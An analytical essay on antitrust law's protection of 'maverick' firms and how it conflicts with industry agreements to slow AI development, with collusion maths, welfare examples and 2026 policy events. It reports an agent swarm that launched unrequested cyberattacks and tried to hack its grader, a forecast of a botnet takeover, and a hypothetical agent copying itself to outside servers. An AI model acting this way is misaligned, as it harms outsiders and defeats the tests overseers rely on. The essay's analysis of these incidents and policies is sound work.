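# When a maverick firm harms the public: antitrust and industry restraint on AI autonomy

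## What a maverick firm is and why antitrust law protects it

In antitrust law, which keeps firms competing, a maverick is a firm whose incentives or conduct disrupt coordination among its rivals. Rivals coordinate when they limit competition among themselves, either by agreement or because each expects the others to do the same. A maverick cuts its price when the others hold theirs, or releases a product that they would rather not have to match. Its customers usually gain, and so do its rivals' customers if the rivals have to respond. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe are therefore wary of mergers that would remove such a firm.

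This favourable view becomes awkward when the rivals are coordinating on safety. A safety restraint is a limit that firms adopt on what they build or release, to reduce harm to people in or outside the market. Suppose several developers of artificial intelligence agree to hold back systems with a high degree of AI autonomy, meaning the ability to pursue long tasks and act on the world with little human supervision. The agreement works only while every capable developer keeps to it. A developer that releases such a system anyway gives customers something its rivals were jointly withholding, which is the conduct that makes a maverick valuable under antitrust law and that the restraint is meant to prevent. The example resembles recent events. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September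 2026.

### How the definition has changed

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission review mergers in the United States and publish guidelines on how they decide which ones to challenge. Mavericks entered the guidelines in 1992, when the Department of Justice described them as firms with a "greater economic incentive to deviate from the terms of coordination" than most of their rivals have. A firm with idle capacity can have this incentive because it can sell much more by undercutting the others, and a firm with few existing sales can have it because it gives up little by accepting a lower price on them. For example, a firm that sells 5 units and could make 15 can triple its sales by undercutting, while one that sells 40 and cannot make more would only reduce its own revenue. A firm that can expand in secret is also a likely maverick, because its rivals won't know to retaliate.

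By 2010 the emphasis had moved from a firm's incentives to its role. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (2010) define a maverick as a firm that "plays a disruptive role in the market to the benefit of customers". It might threaten an established firm with a new technology, or have a record of resisting industry norms "to cooperate on price setting or other terms of competition".

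The agencies withdrew that text in December 2023. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 3*, the replacement's chapter on coordination, defines a maverick as "a firm with a disruptive presence in a market" and treats it as a check on coordination only as long as it keeps the incentives that make it disruptive. The agencies may now conclude that a merger materially raises the risk of coordination if any of three primary factors is present: a highly concentrated market, a history of attempts to coordinate, or the loss of a maverick. The leaders of both agencies confirmed on 18 February 2025, under a new administration, that these guidelines remain in effect, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025).

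Much of the theory comes from the antitrust scholar Jonathan Baker. Merger law had long judged the danger of a merger by the number and size of the firms in the market, but courts were losing confidence in that inference. Baker (2002), in *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, proposed to rebuild the analysis around the particular firm that "constrains prices when industry coordination is incomplete". This was attractive because, as Kolasky (2002) explained in *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review*, a Justice Department speech, economists could list the conditions that coordination needs but could say little about whether losing one firm would make it more likely, except perhaps when a merger cut the number of firms from three to two. Baker argued that a merger helps the remaining firms coordinate if it removes a maverick and no other firm can take over its role, but changes little if it removes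 a firm that always went along with the industry.

### Why one firm can undo coordination

Competing firms face a prisoner's dilemma over price. They all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each would earn even more by cutting its own price while the others keep theirs high. If the firms competed only once, every firm would undercut. Kolasky explained that repeated competition changes this, because a firm that undercuts can expect its rivals to punish it later.

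We can calculate how much firms must value future profit to keep colluding. If n equal firms sell the same product and all charge the price a monopolist would, together they earn the monopoly profit M each period, so each gets M/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the common price captures the whole market and earns almost all of M for one period. After that, the others compete on price too, which drives the price down to cost and everyone's profit to zero. The discount factor δ is the value a firm puts today on one dollar of profit next period. A firm with δ = 0.9 values that dollar at 90 cents today.

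Keeping to the arrangement is then worth

M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + … = (M/n) / (1 − δ),

and breaking it is worth M. The firm keeps to it only if

(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

M cancels out because a richer market raises the rewards for loyalty and for breach in the same proportion, so it does not help hold the group together. The threshold rises with the number of firms, from 0.5 with two firms to 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. If the game goes on forever, cooperation is an equilibrium only when the firms are patient enough. Kolasky put the theory more loosely, telling his audience that cooperation is always an equilibrium in such a game.

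Suppose the monopoly profit is $100 million a year and four firms split it equally, so each earns $25 million by keeping to the arrangement. For three of them δ is 0.9, which makes doing so worth $250 million to each, more than the $100 million from a breach. The fourth is short of cash and doubts that it will survive long, so its δ is 0.6. Keeping to the arrangement is worth only $62.5 million to this firm, so it undercuts the others. However patient the other three are, they can respond only by starting the price war that ends the arrangement.

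The other firms could instead offer the impatient firm a larger share of the profit. A firm will stay in the arrangement only if it gets at least 1 − δ of the profit, so the impatient firm needs 40%. That would leave 20% for each of the other three, which at δ = 0.9 would accept as little as 10%, so a workable split exists if the firms can find it. If the other three had a δ of 0.75, each would need 25%. The four firms would then need 115% of the profit in total, and no split could work. The claim that one impatient firm breaks the arrangement is therefore strictly true when shares are equal. When shares are unequal, it depends on how much profit the patient firms can give up and still want to stay, and on whether they can negotiate an uneven split without antitrust authorities detecting it.

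Secrecy makes the condition harder to meet. If rivals take two periods to notice a breach, the firm that cheats collects M twice, and with four firms the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.87. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that would-be colluders have to reach terms, detect cheating and punish it, and the 1992 guidelines adopted that framework. If the firms know when the arrangement will end, it fails from the start. Nobody can punish a breach in the last period, so every firm breaches then. That leaves them nothing to lose by breaching in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Uncertainty about the end date can restore cooperation.

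Regulators cannot directly observe a firm's discount factor, so Baker suggested looking for a firm that starts price cuts or refuses to follow increases, one whose cost changes move the market price, or one with traits such as low costs and spare capacity. Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel (2020), in *Endogenous Maverick Behavior*, object that traits explain too little, because every industry has a firm with the lowest costs but not every industry has a recognised maverick. In their model, a small, low-cost entrant with limited capacity faces a large incumbent. While the entrant is small, the incumbent does better by keeping the price up, and the entrant does best by selling everything it can make at that price. As the entrant grows, its own output pushes the price down, and past a certain size it earns more by cooperating with the incumbent. On this account, "maverick" describes a strategy that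 a firm follows while it is profitable, so protecting the firm does not guarantee that the behaviour will last.

### AT&T and T-Mobile

The best-known American example is AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile USA. AT&T was the country's second-largest mobile carrier. The Department of Justice filed its *Complaint* (2011) in federal court in Washington on 31 August of that year to block the purchase. CDRinfo's *U.S. Justice Department Files Antitrust Lawsuit to Block AT&T's Acquisition of T-Mobile* quotes the department calling T-Mobile "a disruptive force through low pricing and innovation". T-Mobile had sold the first Android handset and a variety of unlimited plans, and it was the first to build a nationwide network on HSPA+, a faster data standard. The complaint also cited an AT&T employee who observed that AT&T had added HSPA+ devices in reaction to T-Mobile's. That remark is good evidence that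 a maverick helps even people who never buy from it, because AT&T's own subscribers got better phones as a result.

AT&T argued that the merger would improve its network. The Department of Justice replied that AT&T could get substantially the same improvements by investing in its own network, without eliminating a close competitor. Sprint (2011), a smaller rival, also sued, calling T-Mobile a "low price and innovative maverick competitor". It said the deal would leave AT&T and Verizon with more than three quarters of all wireless services. The department's opposition stopped the merger.

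Few merger cases depend on the maverick concept this clearly. Kwoka and colleagues cite a count showing that nearly 20% of the mergers the Federal Trade Commission challenged over coordination between 1993 and 2003 involved an alleged maverick, usually as a supporting argument. In Europe, *The Role of the Maverick Firm Concept in European Commission Merger Decisions* (Bromfield and Olczak, 2018) covers 274 merger decisions from 2000 to 2013 that raised competition concerns. The Commission considered whether a firm was a maverick in 22 of them and established that it was in five. Regulators' treatment of mavericks can also look inconsistent. The Justice Department later let T-Mobile buy Sprint, partly on the theory that another company, Dish, would become the new maverick, but Kwoka and colleagues found no explanation of how Dish would take on that role.

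### What the presumption takes for granted

The case for protecting T-Mobile assumed that cheap calls and unlimited plans are good for the people who buy them and harm no one else, which nobody had to argue. The general presumption in favour of mavericks rests on the same assumption. The reasoning is that the public benefits when a maverick supplies what coordinating rivals withhold, but this follows only if what they withhold is good for buyers and harmless to others.

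The first half of that premise is fairly visible in the guidelines. The 2010 definition includes the benefit to customers, and the agencies explained in the same document that they normally judge mergers by their impact on customers, both direct buyers and final consumers. In 1992 the Justice Department was likewise concerned with coordinated interaction "that harms consumers". Neither text includes people outside the market in its definition. This hardly matters for most products, but it matters a great deal when a product causes external harm, which falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller and is not reflected in the price.

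The wording of the 2023 guidelines widens this gap. They recognize that firms can coordinate on any dimension of competition, including product features, and their definition of a maverick no longer mentions customers. A shared refusal to ship a feature can therefore count as coordination, just as a shared refusal to discount can, and a firm that ships the feature is disruptive whatever the feature does. The premise that disruption benefits the public is usually safe for prices, because buyers are better off paying less, but it has to be checked for features, because outsiders would pay to keep some of them off the market.

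### Agreements, parallel conduct and the two rules

Merger law protects mavericks indirectly, by stopping rivals from buying them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 deals with coordination itself, prohibiting contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Since almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. It applies only where two or more parties have acted together.

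If four AI developers each have an autonomous agent ready for release and one decides alone to wait six months, Section 1 does not prohibit the delay. If the other three notice and each decides, for its own reasons, that it can wait too, customers face the same delay from all four, but there is still no agreement. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, or tacit coordination. Farrell's *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"* explains that a firm has less reason to cut its price if it expects its rivals to respond by cutting theirs, which weakens competition and raises prices. Because Section 1 often does not cover such conduct, the agencies rely on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the merger statute, to prevent the market structures that encourage it. Mavericks matter to the agencies largely because a firm that refuses to go along may be the only thing disrupting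 coordination that is otherwise legal.

If the four developers meet and promise one another to wait, they have an agreement. The disputed cases fall between a promise and a silent pattern. Firms communicate their intentions and then act consistently with them, and courts have to decide whether that amounts to an agreement. Four consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 say these companies did have an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

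Once there is an agreement, its legality depends on which of two tests the court applies. Under the per se rule, some agreements between rivals are illegal whatever their justification. The standard example is price fixing, and others are rigging bids and dividing up customers. Courts regard these agreements as so reliably harmful that a full inquiry into each one would waste effort. Defendants may not argue that their price was fair or their motives good, so the dispute is about whether they agreed at all. Tyler Baker notes in *Proof of Conspiracy in Vertical and Horizontal Price-Fixing Cases* that the cases have dwelt on what counts as proof of concerted action to fix prices, because that proof establishes liability.

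Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm, such as higher prices or lower output in a defined market. The defendants may then offer a justification, for instance that a common technical standard gives buyers more choice by letting their products work together. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

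## What an agreement to limit AI autonomy would restrict

Developers could limit AI autonomy at several points, from when they train a model to when a customer's agent acts. Where they do so matters for competition because it determines what customers lose and how easily rivals can detect a breach of the agreement.

The earliest point at which an agreement could restrict development is the training run, the large computation that produces a model. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A narrower restraint would cover automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. Developers could cap this work without withdrawing any product,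 and customers would notice only a delay in the next model.

Developers could also finish a system and hold back its release. Or they could release it with fewer permissions. For example, an agent might prepare a payment but need a person to send it. Customers would then get the product, but it would do less for them.

Pacing, the form at the centre of the 2026 debate, would slow improvement in frontier capabilities without halting development. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Felstead reports that this length is doubling roughly every four months, a rate that would increase it eightfold in a year. If developers agreed to stretch the doubling time to eight months, the length would still nearly triple in a year.

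If a firm releases a system that the agreement forbids, its rivals learn of it almost at once, because the firm has to offer the system to customers. Rivals cannot see training runs or automated research inside another company, and secrecy makes any agreement harder to sustain. An agreement to limit research or the pace of development therefore needs someone who can inspect each company, and a limit on pace also needs an accepted measure of capability.

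### From a firm's own policy to a legal duty

A firm's own policy is the weakest commitment because the firm can change it whenever it likes. A firm that pauses alone also falls behind its competitors. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, conceded in an essay that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation the institute thinks is missing.

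A public conditional promise goes a little further. In the same essay, which Felstead quotes, the institute wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading labs verifiably did the same. Such a promise protects a firm from having to stop alone, but it doesn't get any firm to stop, because two firms that make it to each other both keep their word if neither pauses. The word "expect" also allows the institute to continue even if the other labs pause.

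Developers could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this version more defensible under antitrust law than a direct agreement, because no developer would promise anything directly to a rival, but not safe, because one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work.

In a direct agreement, rivals promise one another to stop under stated conditions, and they can set penalties for breach. A statute could impose the same conditions as a legal duty on every firm, including a maverick that refuses to join an agreement or sign an auditor's contract.

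### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Felstead calls a 2023 scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett the most developed proposal for a pause. Failed tests trigger it, so developers do not have to agree a date in advance. It has five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause development of similar models.
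4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to mitigate it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Suppose lab A finds that its new agent can copy itself onto outside servers without permission. The lab stops work on the agent and notifies labs B, C and D. B and C stop too because they are building comparable agents, while D carries on because its model is much weaker. A then finds a change in training that removes the behaviour. B and C adopt the change, and all three labs resume work once their agents pass a test for the behaviour.

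The notice in step three changes A's incentives. If A had only its own policy, it would lose ground to B and C by testing honestly. Under the scheme they stop as well, so A has less reason to run a weak test or hide a bad result. But a lab that is falling behind could halt its rivals by reporting a failure, so somebody has to check the report. The rule also lets D catch up, and a lab outside the scheme gains even more because it can keep working on the capability that the others have stopped developing.

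Much therefore depends on what counts as a similar model and who decides that a threshold has been met. The Anthropic Institute likewise wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Versions of the scheme range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a formal agreement. Felstead points out that the stronger versions include notice, verification and penalties for defection, which make a pause more likely to hold but are also good evidence that competitors have made an agreement.

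### Amodei's September essay

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories argued that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

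On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

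His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By Amodei's account, a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader" scoring its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

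The incident is direct evidence that agents can go far beyond their task and attack outsiders, which is a clear external harm. It is much weaker evidence about the botnet forecast, which depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether safeguards improve in the meantime, because a small incident cannot show either.

Amodei thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents and there was little to learn from studying them. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He proposed three steps:

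- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team verifies that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
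- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Embedded evaluators do not slow development, but without them no company could tell whether its rivals were keeping to a limit.

The third step is important because, as Amodei accepts in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that US companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and do not slow down, they will reach any given capability eight months after the American labs would have reached it at full speed. Pacing among the American labs can therefore delay the first arrival of a dangerous capability by eight months at most. A delay of the year or two that Amodei wants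 would require a lead that long, or something that slows the Chinese developers as well.

### Replies from the other labs

The heads of three rival labs answered the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of them named a rate, a test or a starting date in these replies. They endorsed a goal, but the consumers suing in *Buist v. Anthropic*, the case Stan describes, allege that the companies had an agreement.

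OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed on 15 September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Lehane did not expect to need an antitrust waiver. Amodei had asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, possibly through waivers. The idea made the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission "deeply suspicious".

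David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, an attempt to turn regulation to the companies' own advantage. The dare is a fair test of whether a company sincerely supports embedded evaluators, since it can invite them in by itself. It works poorly for slowing down, because a lab might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone.

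### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI (the older name of SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

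1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
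4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, although an auditor can assess controls without an employee's access. None of the layers limits training, automated research or the pace of improvement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and police yourselves. The same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant.

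Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### From coordination to legislation

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared in November and emphasized the law more. It outlines federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would mostly produce information about what developers are doing. The speed limit would restrict automated AI research directly, and pacing would restrict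 the rate of progress more broadly.

Amodei also wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from liability for harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he is much less impressed by Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of leading the industry and getting rivals to copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the strategy encourages a dangerous race and produces too little safety in return.

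None of the measures below, as they stood in early December 2026, legally obliges a developer to slow down.

| Measure | What it would limit | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinated pausing | Work on models similar to one that failed a test | A 2023 proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly, but outsiders could verify other limits | Anthropic has committed to them and begun working with them; Amodei wants governments to require them of other frontier companies |
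| Coordination among companies in democracies | The rate of unchecked AI progress | A proposal that three rival lab heads endorsed in general terms |
| White House accord | Models' unintended hacking and access to systems | A voluntary commitment by six companies |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Automated AI research | A proposal for federal legislation |

Anthropic describes its voluntary actions as first steps towards following the five principles, and it hopes to formalize them over time. Until a law or contract requires these actions, Anthropic can reverse them.

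### Who would gain from slowing down together

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A supporter would see this as the solution to a collective action problem, in which each lab fears losing its place if it slows down alone but would keep it if all of them slowed down together.

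A critic can read the same words as a promise to the companies that are ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Both readings can be true of one arrangement, and how much the leader gains depends on the details. If a follower is six months behind and both labs drop to half speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present position, so an equal slowdown doubles the lead in time. A pause that begins only when a model fails a danger test can shrink the lead, because the leader stops first and the follower keeps going until its own models reach a similar level. Amodei's sentence is therefore more reassuring to the leading labs if pacing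 means a common speed limit than if it means pausing at a threshold.

### Firms and governments that objected

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, made the most detailed objection from a competitor. Cohere is a Canadian developer whose systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published the day after Amodei's essay, Gomez called the leading companies' request to bend competition rules "a cartel by any other name". He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them.

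Gomez compared the proposed evaluators to credit rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose ratings would count under its capital rules. It never published criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the agencies gave subprime mortgage securities their top grade before the financial crisis. The comparison is a good argument against a closed list of evaluators paid by the developers. It does not show that pacing would fail to reduce harm, and Cohere has its own interest in keeping larger rivals from writing the rules. Gomez also did not say that Cohere would release a system that others had judged too dangerous, so his objection does not by itself make the company a maverick on safety.

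Meta's position was mixed. Five days after the essay, Hoffman (2026) wrote in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Zuckerberg wanted no part of an AI counterpart to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production, and that technology executives were too competitive to sustain one. Zuckerberg signed the White House accord twelve days later, which is consistent with her account because the accord does not limit output.

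Developers of open-weight models publish a model's parameters so that others can run and modify it on their own computers. A developer cannot recall released copies or control which permissions users give them, so a pause would have to come before release. In July many of the biggest AI companies signed a letter from Nvidia's Huang supporting open-weight models. Cohere signed and Anthropic did not, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026). The letter is evidence of a disagreement about openness, but it cannot count as a refusal of Amodei's plan because it came before his essay.

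On 14 September, China's foreign ministry criticized Amodei's call for the United States to curb Chinese AI, according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). That call is separate from the proposed slowdown at home. Four days later, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the slowdown itself. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the proposal to a wish to maintain market dominance, noting that the same companies were still accelerating their computing power, new models and plans to sell shares.

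Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back. These objections came from a ministry, a newspaper and a government adviser, so they are poor evidence of what a Chinese AI company would do if its American rivals offered to slow down and let it check that they had.

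## When breaking a restraint lowers welfare: the condition and a worked example

When a maverick breaks a safety restraint, the public gains if the benefit to customers exceeds the harm to everyone else. A made-up market can show how to compare the two.

Suppose buyers take Q units of a product when the price is 100 − Q dollars, so each dollar off the price sells one more unit. A unit costs $20 to make. It also does h dollars of external harm. Welfare is the sum of everyone's gains and losses: what the units are worth to their buyers, minus the cost of making them, minus the harm to outsiders. The price itself drops out because it only moves money from buyers to firms. The first buyer values a unit at about $100 and each later buyer values one a dollar less, so Q units are worth 100Q − Q²/2 in total, and welfare is

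W = (80 − h)Q − Q²/2.

If the firms compete fully on price, the price falls to $20 and they sell 80 units. If they form a cartel, they choose the quantity that maximizes their joint profit, (80 − Q)Q, which is 40 units at $60 each. Welfare is then 3,200 − 80h under competition and 2,400 − 40h under the cartel. A maverick that breaks the cartel and brings on full competition changes welfare by

800 − 40h.

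With no external harm, the public gains $800, and this kind of gain is the usual reason for protecting mavericks. Each dollar of harm per unit reduces the gain by $40, because the market now sells 40 more units. The gain falls to zero at h = 20. Above that level, the maverick makes the public as a whole worse off, and the presumption in favor of protecting it reverses.

The same reasoning applies to any market. Each extra unit changes welfare by what its buyer would pay, minus the cost of making it and the harm it causes. Added output therefore raises welfare only if the harm per unit is less than the average gap between what buyers would pay and the cost of production. Between 40 and 80 units, that gap shrinks steadily from $40 to zero, so it averages $20.

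A smaller breach has a higher threshold. If the maverick raises sales only from 40 to 50, the gap falls from $40 to $30 and averages $35, so the breach lowers welfare only if h is above 35. At h = 30, welfare rises from 1,200 to 1,250 as sales go from 40 to 50, then falls to 800 if they reach 80. Someone judging a maverick therefore has to predict how far its rivals will follow it.

The best quantity is 80 − h. Missing it by some number of units, in either direction, lowers welfare by half the square of that number. At h = 30 the best quantity is 50, so the cartel sells 10 units too few and competitive firms sell 30 too many. The cartel therefore does less damage. It sells too much only when h exceeds 40, and when h exceeds 80 nobody should make the product at all.

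Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, works through a nearly identical market for beer. Demand is 10 − q, and each beer costs 2 to make and does 4 of harm to others when drunk. Welfare is zero under competition and 8 under monopoly. This is the example above at h = 40 with smaller units, and h = 40 is the only level of harm at which the monopolist's output maximizes welfare. Hemel acknowledges choosing the numbers to get that result.

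### Who gains and who loses

At h = 30, the maverick's buyers and its rivals' buyers together gain $2,400. The firms lose their $1,600 of cartel profit, and harm to outsiders rises from $1,200 to $2,400, so the public is $400 worse off. Someone who counted only the buyers would see the same $2,400 gain even if h were 300.

American courts do much the same. According to Weinstein (2026), they focus exclusively on harm to consumers and typically test for it by asking whether the defendant restricted output. A maverick that doubles output from 40 to 80 does well on that test no matter how much harm each unit causes.

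Newman (2022), in *The Output-Welfare Fallacy*, argues that output is a poor proxy even for consumer welfare. One of his examples is credit card rewards. Rewards cards cost shops more to accept, and the card networks' contracts stop shops from passing that cost on to the people who use them, so shops raise prices for everybody. Each shopper does better by using a rewards card, but when they all do, even cardholders can end up worse off despite the rise in card use, because the networks keep part of the money.

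The example suggests that an antitrust court could take some external harm into account under its existing standard, as long as the victims are also consumers. This would not help a bystander whose bank or hospital is attacked by someone else's agent.

### The theory of second best

Economists have long known that fixing one fault in a market can make the outcome worse. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated the idea in general form in a 1956 article, which Harry Johnson encouraged them to publish (Gradoz 2025, *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*). An efficient market has to meet several conditions at once, including that the price equals the cost of one more unit and that buyers and sellers bear all the costs of their trade. If a market violates two or more conditions, removing one violation may not help, and adding another might.

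The cartel in the example violates the first condition by charging $60 for something that costs $20, and the external harm violates the second. A maverick corrects the first violation but not the second, so we need a value for h before the theory can predict whether welfare will rise or fall.

Critics see this as a reason to keep the theory out of policy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* describes its use there as "filling imaginary economic boxes", a phrase that echoes the historian J. H. Clapham's 1922 complaint about other economic categories. The criticism is partly fair, because almost every market has some second fault that a cartel's lawyer could cite. The theory shows only that more competition is not necessarily better, and it cannot justify any particular restraint on its own.

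The economist James Buchanan showed in 1969 that adding a restraint can also lower welfare, as when a government taxes a polluting monopolist. Suppose the harm per unit, h, is $10 in the example. The best quantity is 70, but the monopolist sells 40. A tax equal to the harm makes it cut back to 35, and welfare falls from $2,000 to $1,837.50. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *17.4 Market Structure and Externalities* gives the general result that a competitive market always produces too much of the harm, while a market without full competition may produce too much or too little. So external harm does not by itself justify a further restraint on firms that are already limiting output to raise profits.

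Hemel recounts how Buchanan later offered what he called a defence of organized crime, arguing that a cartel of criminals would supply less crime than competing criminals would. The economist Jürgen Backhaus replied that a large criminal organization might also have lower costs, and so commit more crime. Something similar could happen in AI if companies that met to discuss safety also shared research that sped them all up.

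Hammer (2000), in *Antitrust Beyond Competition*, applied second-best reasoning to antitrust. He proposed a legal defence for restraints that offset another failure in the same market, and external harm was one of his examples.

### Crane and the tobacco industry

In *Harmful Output in the Antitrust Domain* (2005), the legal scholar Daniel Crane argued that antitrust should not blindly seek to increase output in "net-harm" industries such as tobacco. Antitrust condemns cartels because they hold back output that would benefit people. That reason does not apply when the output does more harm than good, and a successful case against a cigarette cartel leaves the public with cheaper cigarettes and more smoking. Newman counts the article among the few that openly depart from the focus on output, but he notes that it deals only with net-harm products and that its recommendations are similarly limited.

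American cigarette regulation shows this conflict in practice. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission let Reynolds, the maker of Camel, buy Lorillard, the maker of Newport, on condition that Reynolds sell four other brands to a competitor, Imperial. It was trying to create a maverick. According to the O'Neill Institute's *Competing to Smoke*, the commission wanted Imperial to have a reason to cut the prices of its new brands and win market share. Meanwhile, a 2009 statute had given the Food and Drug Administration the job of getting people to smoke less. The institute says the law did not allow the commission to consider public health at all.

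The cigarette companies have used the argument themselves. In 1997 four of the largest proposed a national settlement that included a partial exemption from antitrust law, and the commission opposed it. Abramson (2008), in *Let Them Eat Smoke*, thought the commission's concerns about consumers were valid but that a carefully tailored exemption could still have improved public health. *Would Big Tobacco Have Been Better?* examines the government's 1911 break-up of American Tobacco and finds, in a theoretical model, that monopoly is the better market structure in some cases.

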